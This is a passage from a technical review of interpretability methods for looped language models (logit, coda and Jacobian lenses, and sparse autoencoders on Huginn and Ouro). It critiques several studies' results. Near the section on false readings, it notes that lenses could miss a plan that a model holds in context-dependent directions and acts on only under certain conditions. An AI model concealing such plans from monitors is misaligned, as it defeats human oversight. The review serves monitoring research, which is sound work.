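For the first 100 questions, they decoded the state at the last position after every virtual layer and recorded how highly each readout ranked the token that the model eventually predicted. In an ordinary transformer, this rank usually improves fairly smoothly with depth. In Huginn, it rose and fell with every iteration. With the logit lens, the predicted token ranked well after most layers and badly after R4, and with the coda lens the pattern was reversed.

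The decoded tokens show the same reversal. These are the five leading tokens at iteration 16 in one of the examples that Lu and colleagues print:

| Layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| R3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

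Across the 100 questions, nearly all of the coda lens's top five tokens at R4, the end of each Huginn iteration, were digits or minus signs. The logit lens produced almost none from the same vectors, so someone who used it alone would conclude that the state there is gibberish.

Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 differs because its output goes to both the next iteration and the coda. Neither requires a state that lines up with the output matrix, because the adapter before R1 and the coda layers before the output matrix can translate from whatever format R4 uses.

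The table also suggests that a sensible-looking readout can mislead. The coda lens is exact at R4, and iteration 16 was the last, so the bottom right cell holds the model's real output. If the lists run from most to least probable, Huginn's answer began with 6, while the logit lens ranked 5 first at R1, R2 and R3. The other two examples that Lu and colleagues print for this iteration have the same kind of mismatch. An observer who took the first digit at R3 as the model's current answer would have been wrong in all three examples.

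At the first iteration, the coda lens at R4 gave the same top five tokens in all three examples (a minus sign, "Question", "Your", "Answer" and "The"). The model had evidently encoded that a question needed an answer, but these tokens didn't depend on the numbers.

### Does the intermediate result appear first?

If Huginn works out (2 + 4) − 1 in steps, it needs the intermediate result, 6, before it can reach the final answer, 5, so 6 should rise in rank first. Lu and colleagues tested this on the 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They tracked the ranks of both digits over the 16 iterations, using the logit lens at R3 and the coda lens at R4, where each lens had worked best.

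On average, both digits rose together within the first few iterations, with the final result ahead. Lu and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a hidden chain of thought. But they also report that the two digits swap places at around iteration 6 in most examples, which is hard to reconcile with the final result being consistently ahead. They don't say which digit led before the swap. If the intermediate result led, as it would in a step-by-step calculation, the averages would have hidden it.

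The experiment could also have missed an intermediate result because it read only the last position. A causal transformer can add 2 and 4 at the closing bracket and store the result there, where later positions can retrieve it through attention. In that case, only the answer needs to appear at the last position. In addition, the coda lens at R4 shows what the model would output next, so it could miss a 6 that the model is holding in order to subtract 1 from it.

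Lu and colleagues also chose a weak comparison token, "the", which is an unlikely answer to any sum. All digits probably become more likely relative to "the" once the model starts to predict a number, so even an early rise of the intermediate digit would have proved little. A digit that appears neither in the question nor in its solution would have been a better control.

Lu and colleagues say that their results don't rule out hidden reasoning that these lenses cannot detect, and this caution is justified. In the small looped model that Sesodia and colleagues trained to follow links, the intermediate nodes became readable in order, but only with probes trained to find each node.

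### Answers that change between iterations

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion about the same model. They wrote 260 four-choice questions covering factual recall, definitions, logic, arithmetic and deliberately misleading wording. They ran Huginn for 30 iterations, applied the coda after each one, and recorded the probability of each of the four options. They repeated every question with 25 random answer orders because language models often favour an option for its place in the list.

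In one multiple-choice question, the model is told that starfish aren't fish and has to pick what they are classified as. In the first iterations, the four options have similar probabilities. Then "fish" becomes the most probable, and later "echinoderm" overtakes it. Cui and Ye describe this as a search in which the model explores, commits tentatively, and then either converges or backtracks.

A backtrack occurs when one option leads for at least three iterations in a row, another option later leads for at least three, and the second option is the final answer. 32% of instances contain a backtrack. In 72% of backtracks, the abandoned option was the wrong answer whose wording was most similar to the question, as measured with sentence embeddings. The final answer was correct in 52% of backtracks.

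Von Busch (2026) saw a similar change in a 30-hour project that independently rediscovered the coda lens. According to the write-up, BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, Huginn was adding 732 and 359 over 32 iterations. For the third digit of the answer, 1091, the leading token was "0" up to iteration 22 and "9" from iteration 23, so a run of 16 iterations would have produced the wrong digit. This is one example, but because the coda lens is exact at that point, the provisional answer did change.

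Cui and Ye's description of the early phase as exploration is less well supported. They say every iteration is "decoder-ready" because training used variable iteration counts, but training almost never stopped at the first few iterations. Roughly equal probabilities early on may therefore mean only that the model has no preference yet.

The averaging could also produce this pattern. If Huginn always put most of its probability on the first-listed option in its early iterations, random ordering would place each option first about a quarter of the time, and all four would average near 25%. The plot would look as if Huginn weighed the options evenly, even though it favored one in every run. Cui and Ye also plot entropy, which starts high and falls. This would rule out the explanation if they computed entropy for each order before averaging, but they don't say whether they did.

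### What the backtracking percentages mean

Cui and Ye state that instances with a backtrack have "34% higher accuracy" than those without, and don't give either accuracy. The figure could be a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. Their other numbers make the relative reading much more likely. The option adopted in a backtrack is by definition the final answer, so about 52% of the backtracking instances end correctly. A difference of 34 points would leave the rest at 18%, well below guessing. A relative gain of 34% puts them at

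$$\frac{52\%}{1.34} \approx 39\%$$

which is a gap of about 13 points.

Cui and Ye attribute this gap to the revisions, but they compare different questions, so selection could explain it. Perhaps the most misleading questions keep the model on the same wrong option throughout. Those questions would lower the average of the group without backtracks, and the gap would be weak evidence of what a revision contributes.

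It would be better to compare each instance before and after the reversal. The coda lens makes this easy, since the leading option at iteration 8 is what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. Cui and Ye nearly report this comparison. Their table splits the abandoned options into the most similar distractor (72%), the second most similar (22%) and the least similar (6%). These add up to 100%, so the table includes no cases in which the model abandoned the correct answer. Either this never happened, and no reversal could have done harm, or they left such cases out. If they left them out, we would need to know how many there were to tell whether backtracking helps on balance.

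The same calculation affects the baselines. Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance level of 25%, because there are four options. If the abandoned option is always one of the three distractors, chance is 33%. The 52% should also be compared with 33%, because a model that leaves a distractor and picks at random from the other three options would pick the correct one that often. Both results remain above chance, but by less than the paper suggests.

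Cui and Ye also misstate the effect of difficulty. They made an easy version of every question by replacing the distractors with obviously unrelated options. They regard exploration as over once the decoded distribution has barely changed for three iterations in a row. By this measure, the original questions needed 54% more iterations than the easy ones, but in the abstract they claim that easy options shorten exploration by 54%. The reduction is actually 35%, since the original question takes 15.4 iterations if the easy one takes 10.

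Only the wrong options differed between the two versions, so their plausibility must have caused the delay. In a third version without a correct option, the entropy stayed high through all 30 iterations. The exact readout therefore gives an observer some information about how difficult a question is for the model, at least for one 3.5-billion-parameter model and a small set of made-up questions.

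### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the two teams looked for different things. In a multiple-choice question, every candidate is something the model might output next, so a change in the model's answer has to appear in the next-token distribution. In Lu and colleagues' sums, the intermediate result is not a candidate answer, so Huginn could revise its answers often without ever giving the intermediate digit much probability.

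The studies also used different measures. Cui and Ye looked for a change of leader within each instance, at whatever iteration it happened. Lu and colleagues averaged ranks over 67 questions, which blurs events that happen at different iterations in different questions. They also stopped at 16 iterations, too early to see a change like the one von Busch reported at iteration 23.

The choice of which state to decode matters least. Cui and Ye decoded the state at the end of each iteration, and so did Lu and colleagues in the coda-lens half of their analysis. The other half used the logit lens at R3, which isn't an exact match, but it gave the same answer.

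So Huginn revises provisional answers between iterations, and an observer can see this happen. Neither study shows the steps that lead to a revision. When "echinoderm" overtakes "fish", the model may have compared the options or recalled a fact that took more iterations to have an effect, and the curve would look the same in both cases.

### How training decides which states are readable

During training, Ouro's predictions were scored after every iteration, while Huginn's were scored only after the last. Wang and Reid applied the plain logit lens to both models and, for comparison, to the ordinary model Qwen3.6-27B.

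For Ouro-2.6B, they decoded the hidden state at the end of each loop on Wikipedia text and compared the result with the model's final distribution. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 1.7 nats after loop 1, 0.5 after loop 2 and 0.1 after loop 3. At 1.7 nats, the two distributions differ by a factor of about 5.5 in the probability of a typical token, and at 0.1 nats by about 1.1. The most likely token matched the final one in 60% to 92% of cases, with the best match after loop 3, so the fourth loop changes it only about 8% of the time.

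How well the output head can read a state in Ouro depends much more on whether training applied a loss there than on how close the state is to the output. At virtual layer 190, one layer before the end of the run, the gap was 0.8 nats and the top token matched in 71% of cases. The end of loop 3, 47 layers earlier, had a smaller gap and a higher match rate. This is good evidence for the effect of deep supervision because both measurements come from the same model. A comparison between Huginn and Ouro can't isolate the cause, because the two models also differ in training data, block size and use of input injection.

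On eight chat prompts and the replies to them, Wang and Reid also checked how well the logit lens anticipated the token that the model emitted next:

| State | Leading token is correct | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B, loop ends | 64–71% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Ouro-2.6B, mid-loop | 1–7% | not reported |
| Huginn-3.5B, iterations 4 to 16 | 15–25% | 0.02–0.045 |
| Huginn-3.5B, virtual layer 66 | 63% | 0.47 |
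| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers | at most 9% | 0.003 |

The probabilities are lower bounds because Wang and Reid stored only the top eight tokens of each readout. Huginn is weakly readable throughout, and its readability hardly changes from the fourth iteration to the last. Its top token is correct about a third as often as Ouro's at a loop end, but the probability on the correct token is lower by a factor of 14 or more. In Huginn, the logit lens often ranks the correct token first but spreads most of the probability over thousands of others.

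Part of this gap comes from the choice of lens. The logit lens is exact at the end of each Ouro loop, but in Huginn it skips the coda. A fair comparison would use the coda lens at the end of each Huginn iteration, which Wang and Reid don't report. Their figures suggest that it would do much better. The probability jumps from under 0.05 to 0.47 at virtual layer 66, which by their numbering is the first of the two coda layers.

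Early stopping on Huginn also suggests that the coda lens's exact readout is nearly as good as the final answer once it stops changing. Geiping and colleagues stopped iterating when the KL divergence between two successive outputs fell below 0.0005, which amounts to running the coda lens after every iteration and relying on its output. The score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, went from 5.63 to 5.56.

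Wang and Reid attribute Huginn's weak readability to its random iteration counts, but these can't fully explain it. The output matrix never receives these states directly, so training pushes them only to be decodable by the coda. The plateau also begins at iteration 4, where training almost never stopped. It is more likely that training gave the later iterations a decodable format and that the earlier ones share it because they use the same weights.

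Their results also conflict with those of Lu and colleagues. Wang and Reid find that the logit lens gives the correct token its highest probability at R4, the last layer of each iteration, where Lu and colleagues found gibberish. Running prose has many tokens that are easier to predict than the answer to a sum, but this difference between the studies' texts hardly explains why the best layer in one is the worst in the other. Wang and Reid cite the earlier paper without discussing the conflict. For now, the plain logit lens is not reliable at R4, and the coda lens is available and exact.

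### Small differences between loops add up

Loop 3 matches loop 4 on 92% of tokens, but whether an observer can read it in place of loop 4 depends on how the differing tokens affect the text that follows. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the version fine-tuned to write out its reasoning, had almost the same agreement at its loop ends as the base model, 62% to 90%. Zhu and colleagues ran it on OlympiadBench with one to four loops. It solved 76.4% of the problems with four loops, 75.6% with three, 68.6% with two and 19.0% with one. A solution runs to thousands of tokens, and each differing token becomes part of the text the model continues from. These differences did little harm at 90% agreement but greatly reduced accuracy at the low end.

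Agreement can also be much lower on a particular kind of question than on ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues asked Ouro-1.4B whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from the website Quora meant the same thing. Many of the pairs are ambiguous. The model's answer after loop 2 matched its answer after loop 3 for 55.1% of pairs, and its answer after loop 4 for only 36.1%.

They take this as a sign that the model keeps updating its decision and doesn't merely justify one it made at the start. But there are only two possible answers, so 36% agreement means that loop 4 reversed loop 2's verdict on most pairs, whereas two coin flips would agree half the time. A general shift could produce this figure, with loop 2 leaning towards "same" for most pairs and loop 4 towards "different", or the reverse. The model would then be changing its default answer, with little reconsideration of the individual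 pairs. The number of "same" verdicts at each loop would show whether this happened.

### What the exit gate adds

Ouro has a second built-in signal, the exit gate, which needs no decoding into words. On Wikipedia text, the gate of Ouro-2.6B assigns average stopping probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 to its four loops. Wang and Reid treat the gate as independent confirmation that Ouro has mostly finished by loop 3. The gate supports this only loosely, because it puts almost half of the probability on loop 4, even though that loop changes the leading token in only 8% of cases.

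The way Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in its second stage helps to explain this. Let $I$ be the amount by which the latest loop reduced the prediction error, or zero if it didn't. The target for the probability of continuing was

$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of about 0.90. With no improvement at all, the target is still $\sigma(-0.25) \approx 0.44$. So the gate learned to continue fairly often even when a loop had achieved nothing. It also responds to gains in confidence that leave the leading token unchanged. A low stopping probability is therefore poor evidence that the model is still undecided about what to write.

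### What the next token leaves out

An exact readout shows what the model would write next. In a multiple-choice test, that is the answer, so these tests are unusually favourable to the method. In ordinary prose, the next token is often "the", and a model can be quite certain of it while some larger question remains unresolved. The state can also contain a plan for the next paragraph without giving any token a high probability now.

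Decoding may technically preserve the information in the state. Ouro's state has 2,048 numbers and its output matrix produces 49,152 scores, so if the matrix has full rank, the normalised state can be recovered from the scores. But the content that isn't about the next token would lie in slight differences between the scores of thousands of improbable tokens, and observers look at only the top five or ten.

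In an example from Wang and Reid, a prompt asks Huginn to think of a sport and describe the atmosphere at a big match without naming the sport. After Huginn had written that the stadium was "alive, pulsating with the", the logit lens gave the next word, "excitement", a probability of about 0.06 near the end of the iterations. Nothing in that readout indicated a sport.

Wang and Reid decoded a state from the middle of loop 3 in Ouro, where the logit lens isn't exact. The model was about to write "big", but the top token in the readout was "Football", with "championship" and "stadium" a little further down. The probabilities were at most 0.03, and Ouro later settled on rugby. Wang and Reid picked these states as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens. Still, the readout showed the unstated topic at a point where the output head was never trained to read. A Jacobian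 lens, which first carries the state forward to the end of the loop, gave "football" a probability of 0.50 there.

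## Can a lens fitted at one iteration be used at the others?

Ouro's output head decodes states well at the end of an iteration but poorly in the middle of one. To decode a mid-iteration state, an observer can first estimate how the iteration's remaining layers would change it. The Jacobian lens makes this estimate with one matrix per layer. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2026 for ordinary transformers. A looped model runs the same layers at every iteration, so a matrix fitted for one iteration might also work for the others.

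### From derivatives to words

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. If a hidden state has $d$ numbers, the Jacobian of a later state with respect to an earlier one has $d \times d$ entries. Each entry shows how much one number in the later state changes when one number in the earlier state changes slightly. To fit a lens, one picks an earlier state $\mathbf{h}_v$ and a later state $\mathbf{h}_t$, called the target, computes the Jacobian on many prompts, and averages:

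$$J_{v \to t} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_t}{\partial \mathbf{h}_v}\right]$$

To read a new state, one carries it forward with this matrix and then applies the final normalisation $N$ and the output matrix $W$:

$$\mathbf{z} = N\big(\mathbf{h}_v J_{v \to t}^{\top}\big)\,W$$

The average also runs over later positions in the text, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. The readout therefore shows what a state tends to make the model write from that point on, not just the next token.

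The logit lens is the special case in which $J$ is the identity matrix, so the state goes to the output head unchanged. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) trains a correction for each layer $l$. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) writes the corrected state as $\mathbf{h} + A_l\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_l$, where training adjusts $A_l$ and $\mathbf{b}_l$ to make the decoded prediction resemble the model's final one. This training can exploit any pattern that helps predict the output, including patterns the model's later layers ignore. The Jacobian lens avoids this problem because its matrix comes from the model's own derivatives.

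But averaging loses information. Suppose that a small change in one direction raises the score of "football" by 2 on each of two prompts. The average effect is also 2. If a change in another direction raises the score by 2 on one prompt and lowers it by 2 on the other, the average is 0. The lens then misses this direction, although it matters on both prompts. Ostrow and colleagues write the size of the lens's response to a direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 as a product:

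$$\lVert J\mathbf{u} \rVert = a\,\rho_\tau\,\rho_c$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how well the effects agree across later positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how well they agree across contexts. Both scores run from 0 to 1. In the example, $a$ is 2 for both directions, but $\rho_c$ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The lens therefore works best for content that has much the same effect across positions and contexts, such as the topic of a document.

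*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) offers another interpretation of the average Jacobian, which would be the best linear predictor of the later state from the earlier one if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer states are far from Gaussian, with a few very large values. Whether or not the Gaussian assumption holds, Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, a non-looped model, the lens's error shrinks as the source layer gets closer to the target. Distance matters even more in looped models, because repeating a short block produces a very long stack of layers.

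### Why one lens was not enough

Wang and Reid fitted lenses to Ouro-2.6B, to Huginn at 16 iterations and, for comparison, to Qwen3.6-27B. For each model, they used the same 1,000 prompts from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each prompt had 128 tokens, of which they skipped the first 16.

They first treated each looped model as one long stack and used the final virtual layer as the target for every lens, as one would with an ordinary transformer. These lenses produced punctuation throughout the first three loops on Ouro, and worked only for about the last two iterations on Huginn.

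The size of the average matrix helps explain the failure. On a scale where the identity matrix has size 1, Ouro's matrices average 1.24 one layer before the target, but only 0.13 to 0.3 when the target is more than a loop away. Wang and Reid attribute the drop to cancellation, since over tens of layers the effect of a given change depends more and more on the prompt, and the average approaches zero.

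They then fitted lenses with nearer targets. On Ouro, they used the ends of all four loops. On Huginn, they first used the ends of iterations 4, 8 and 12 and the final output, and later added a target at the end of every other iteration.

The new lenses found content in Ouro's early loops that the first lens missed. For the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the leading words in the middle of loop 1 were "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". By the middle of loop 2, the lens gave "Italy", which the prompt never mentions. When the model had to add 47 and 38, "eighty" was already readable at the end of loop 2, but the answer didn't settle in the middle layers until loop 4.

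Loop ends are good targets on Ouro because the output matrix can decode them directly. The ends of Huginn's iterations are less suitable because these lenses skip the coda, and Lu and colleagues got gibberish when they skipped it on arithmetic questions. Wang and Reid's lenses produced sensible words there, but running the coda on the carried-forward states would follow the model more closely.

Individual examples can make the lens look better than it is on average. In Huginn's description of a stadium, the lens gave "excitement" a probability of 0.88, while the logit lens gave it 0.06. Across eight chat prompts on Qwen, however, the average probability of the next token at layer 36 rose only from 0.003 to 0.019. This average understates how well the lens works, because the lens is meant to show more than the next token.

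### Measuring from the final output or from the nearest target

A layer with fixed weights can have different derivatives at different inputs, so whether a lens transfers depends on how much the states change between iterations.

Wang and Reid first compared lenses that all had Ouro's final output as their target, by flattening each lens matrix into a vector and computing cosines between them. The cosine was 0.989 for neighbouring virtual layers, 0.804 for layers 48 apart and 0.087 for layers 190 apart. It fell smoothly with distance and did not rise at multiples of 48, where the same physical layer runs again. Pairs that shared weights averaged 0.676, compared with 0.711 for all pairs, but this comparison is slightly unfair because pairs that share weights are farther apart on average (about 80 virtual layers, compared with 64). The smooth decline is better evidence that a virtual layer's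 effect on the final output depends on its place in the sequence and is not determined by its weights alone.

The result changes when the lenses being compared each have a nearby target at the same distance. On Huginn, for example, one can compare the map from the second layer of iteration 8 to the end of that iteration with the corresponding map in iteration 12. The last column below converts the cosines into differences. Two matrices of the same size with cosine $c$ differ by $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$ times that size.

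| Lenses compared | Cosine | Difference relative to matrix size |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn, targets at iterations 8 and 12, same distance | 0.9991 | 4% |
| Huginn, misaligned by one iteration | 0.43 | 107% |
| Ouro, loops 3 and 4, same distance | 0.988 | 15% |
| Ouro, average over loops, same distance | 0.885 | 48% |
| Ouro, different distances | 0.716 | 75% |
| Ouro, random pairs | 0.555 | 94% |

Huginn's two sets of lenses are practically interchangeable. Ouro's are interchangeable between loops 3 and 4 at most. Across all of Ouro's loops, the typical difference between lenses is nearly half the size of the lens matrix, although their 32 strongest directions overlap by about 0.85, compared with 0.016 by chance.

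Wang and Reid conclude that a lens fitted at one iteration of Huginn works at all of them. But the figure of 0.9991 compares only the targets at iterations 8 and 12, when most of the computation may already be done. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) recorded the leading token at every iteration in eight looped models. In Huginn, only a third of answer tokens had their final value from the first iteration, and 90% did not reach it until iteration 8 to 11, depending on the dataset. If the states hardly change after iteration 8, the derivatives should hardly change either. This could be another case of the tail blindness that Zhang and colleagues describe, where similarity after a loop has settled hides what happened before.

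A lens from iteration 12 could still fail at iteration 2. Wang and Reid have fitted lenses for every iteration, so they could compare these two directly. They leave runs longer than 16 iterations to future work, but those are worth checking too. In longer runs, a lens will probably transfer for tokens whose states have settled, but the average lens may not suit the few whose states keep orbiting.

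Olszowiec and colleagues also report a result that may help explain why Ouro's lenses transfer less well. In the last layer of Ouro's loop, attention patterns shift somewhat from one iteration to the next, and the shift is nearly the same on every prompt (correlation of 0.95 to 0.98). Such a shift would give each iteration a slightly different average derivative, which a separate lens for each iteration could account for.

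Wang and Reid don't report using one loop's lens to read another loop's states. We can be almost certain what this test would show for Huginn's late iterations. We would need to run it on Ouro, because two matrices can be fairly similar overall and still differ in the few directions that represent a particular concept.

### "Tokyo" is readable only near the target

Wang and Reid gave Huginn the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is" and looked for "Tokyo" with four lenses. They count iterations from zero, while this table counts from one:

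| Target of the lens | Iterations where "Tokyo" ranks first |
|---|---|
| End of iteration 4 | 3 and 4 |
| End of iteration 8 | 8 |
| End of iteration 12 | 11 and 12 |
| Final output | 15 and 16 |

All four rows come from the same run. At iteration 8, the lens aimed at the end of that iteration ranks "Tokyo" first, but the lens aimed at the final output does not. Someone with only the second lens would conclude that Huginn found the answer near the end, although it was readable from the third iteration.

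Wang and Reid call this limit of about two iterations the transport horizon. They also showed that Huginn's state retains information only briefly. The block receives the encoded prompt at every iteration, and partway through a run they replaced it with the encoding of a prompt that differed in one word. The old answer lost its high rank within about two iterations, and the new one came close to first place within about four. The final output switched to the new answer in all 30 tests, even when only four iterations remained. "Tokyo" therefore stays readable because Huginn keeps recomputing it from the prompt.

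A cruder test removed the encoded prompt altogether after eight iterations. The median rank of the answer went from 11 to 2,749 within one iteration, and then to about 40,000. This result is harder to interpret, because the block never ran without the prompt in training, and the missing input may have disrupted it in other ways.

The lens matrices show the same dependence on the prompt. For states inside the loop, the size of the average matrix falls below 0.06 within four or five iterations. It stays between 0.26 and 0.77 for states in the prelude, at any distance from the target, because the prelude's output enters the block again at every iteration.

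### "Italy" does not cross Ouro's loop boundary

To study longer distances on Ouro, Wang and Reid returned to the boot riddle. "Italy" was readable in the middle layers of both loop 2 and loop 3. They used a lens matrix to carry the loop-2 state into loop 3 and checked whether "Italy" was still recoverable. For comparison, they did the same within a single loop and within Qwen:

| Route | Distance in virtual layers | Overall similarity of states (cosine) | "Italy" recovered? |
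|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of a loop to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

Across the boundary, the "Italy" component fell to about a tenth of its value in the real loop-3 state and was no stronger than the components for unrelated concepts, though the state as a whole kept 27% to 46% of its magnitude. The matrix for Qwen carried the concept across 39 layers even with a worse overall match, so distance alone doesn't explain the loss.

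Wang and Reid attribute this to deep supervision. They argue that the next loop nonlinearly converts the decodable state back into a workable one, so one average matrix can't reproduce the step. They conclude that the boundary destroys the concept and the next loop derives it again.

The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the average matrix fails to carry "Italy" from one loop to the next. Within a loop, the lens carried the concept from the middle to the end, and Wang and Reid confirmed that both states contained it. If this holds for loop 2, "Italy" reaches the boundary intact. Loop 3 could then keep it in a new format or work out the country again from the rest of the riddle. We can't tell which from the average matrix. When Wang and Reid edited loop-2 states along lens directions, later loops often restored the original answer, which suggests at least some recomputation.

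The role of deep supervision is also uncertain. Wang and Reid infer it by comparing Ouro with Huginn, which has no loss at the end of each iteration and keeps "Tokyo" readable throughout. But Huginn, unlike Ouro, also receives the prompt again at each iteration, and the linear map fails on Huginn too after about two iterations. Wang and Reid acknowledge that only controlled training runs could separate the effects of supervision, input injection and the rest of the training recipe. The boundary result also relies on a single riddle.

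### Can two short maps replace a long one?

On any one prompt, the chain rule gives the derivative from $v$ to $t$ as the product of the derivatives from $v$ to an intermediate layer $w$ and from $w$ to $t$. Strictly, this applies to the states of all positions taken together, because attention carries effects between positions. The average derivative from $v$ to $t$ may differ from the product of the two average derivatives. Suppose both derivatives are $+1$ on one prompt and $-1$ on another. Their product is 1 on both prompts, so the average derivative from $v$ to $t$ is 1. But each derivative averages 0, so the product of the averages is 0.

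Wang and Reid's factorisation test compares the direct average matrix with the product of the two shorter ones:

| Model | Intermediate layer $w$ | Cosine between direct and composed maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B | Ends of loops 2 and 3 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Layer 24 | 0.69–0.95 |
| Huginn-3.5B | Ends of iterations 8 and 12 | 0.25–0.84 |

On Ouro, one can therefore fit a lens for each loop separately, with enough memory for only one loop at a time, and multiply the matrices to get a longer map. But the product is useful only if the direct map would be. The direct map does not carry "Italy" from loop 2 to loop 3, so a product that reproduces it won't help anyone read the concept. The method also saves little, since fitting all of Ouro's lenses took Wang and Reid less than three hours.

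On Huginn, the composed maps are often poor, and long maps have to be fitted directly. But an observer has little use for maps longer than two iterations, and short ones may be reusable at other iterations. Each Huginn lens matrix has about 28 million entries (5,280 × 5,280). Separate matrices for all 64 looped virtual layers would hold almost 1.8 billion numbers, about half as many as the model has weights. If lenses fitted at one iteration work at all the others, Huginn would need only four matrices, one for each layer of the shared block, or about 112 million numbers.

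### What produces false readings

When some states are closer to their lens targets than others, the readouts can show a trend that isn't in the model. With only four lenses on Huginn, Wang and Reid found more readable words in later iterations, as if the model were accumulating concepts. But the later states were also closer to their lens targets. After they added lenses for the remaining twelve iterations, the total number of words in the top-eight readouts rose from 638 to 1,622, and no layer was empty any more. Instead of rising steadily across iterations, the count now levelled off after the first few and jumped only in the coda.

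A lens can also make a state look empty when the target is too far from the state, because the lens's matrix then maps almost any state to a small, unspecific vector. This is why Ouro's early loops yielded only punctuation when read through the lens.

Standard measures of overall quality don't reliably detect such failures. On Qwen, the lens that recovered "Italy" across 39 layers agreed with the model's final top token only 2% of the time. The map across Ouro's loop boundary matched better overall but lost the concept. Wang and Reid therefore test whether a readout ranks a chosen word far above chance, and whether editing the state along the same direction changes what the model writes.

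Even a well-placed lens can miss something that the model is holding for later. The lens's matrix is an average over Wikipedia text and stays fixed on new prompts, so it would show an unused concept if the model stores it in a direction that usually affects the output. Wang and Reid's claim that the lens can't detect content that isn't currently influencing the next token is therefore not quite right. But the lens would miss concepts stored in directions whose effects are small or vary with the context, as the product formula from Ostrow and colleagues implies. These are more worrying for a monitor because they could include a plan that the model acts on only under certain conditions.

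*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that the lens works mainly with single tokens. An idea that takes a whole phrase to express has no lens direction of its own and may appear only through related words.

Software can also assign states to the wrong iteration. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by rerunning layers while it computes derivatives. The reruns trigger the recording hooks again, which makes the iteration count wrong without raising an error, so Wang and Reid turn checkpointing off.

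### No independent test on a looped model yet

The results on transfer, the two-iteration horizon and Ouro's loop boundary all come from one preprint by Wang and Reid on two small looped models. They repeated the work on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking and found nearly the same factorisation, with an average cosine of 0.962, compared with 0.971 for the original. Because Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is a fine-tuned version of the Ouro model they had already tested, the agreement is only weak evidence that the results hold for other looped transformers.

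No one appears to have independently replicated Wang and Reid's findings on a looped model. Olszowiec and colleagues cover more models and summarise the findings, but they don't fit any Jacobian lenses. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) extends the lens to Mamba, a type of model that updates a recurrent state from one token to the next. Combining readouts of that state with the usual ones gave better results on most of the paper's tests. However, Mamba doesn't repeat layers within a token, so these results can't confirm the findings on Huginn or Ouro.

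The lens has a mixed record on ordinary transformers. Wang and Reid tested it on Qwen and reproduced some, but not all, of the original study's results. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that the lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of GPT-2. The lens was fitted on only 30 text sequences, and refitting it on 150 hardly changed the result. The original study used roughly 1,000, so the failure may come from too little data, but the older model or the method itself could also be the cause.

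Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo would be good models for a replication. Both receive the prompt at every iteration, as Huginn does, but Olszowiec and colleagues found that the leading tokens in these two models usually settle at the first iteration. If input injection causes the two-iteration horizon, both models should have a similar one. Testing lenses on their early iterations would also show whether lenses transfer before a loop has settled.

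## Can one dictionary of features serve every iteration?

Unlike the Jacobian lens, a feature dictionary can have a direction for a concept that no single token names. Training fits the dictionary's directions to the hidden states, and people then label each direction by reading the texts that activate it. This labelling takes a lot of work, and a looped model would need far less of it if one set of features described the states at every iteration.

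Searches of preprints in October 2026 found no feature dictionary trained on a looped language model, though some may exist in code repositories or forum posts. Without direct evidence, the case for any particular design rests on reasoning, supported by measurements from other kinds of network.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder turns a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ of $d$ numbers into a longer list $\mathbf{z}$ of $m$ numbers, almost all of them zero, and rebuilds the state from that list. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the equations for a common version:

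$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features, each a direction of length 1, and $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ to minimise the squared error $\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2$.

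Suppose a dictionary has the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the state is (1.2, 1.6). The first two features can be combined to give this state, but with $k = 1$ the autoencoder can use only one feature. It uses the third, which reproduces the state exactly with an activation of 2.

### Why features might keep their directions

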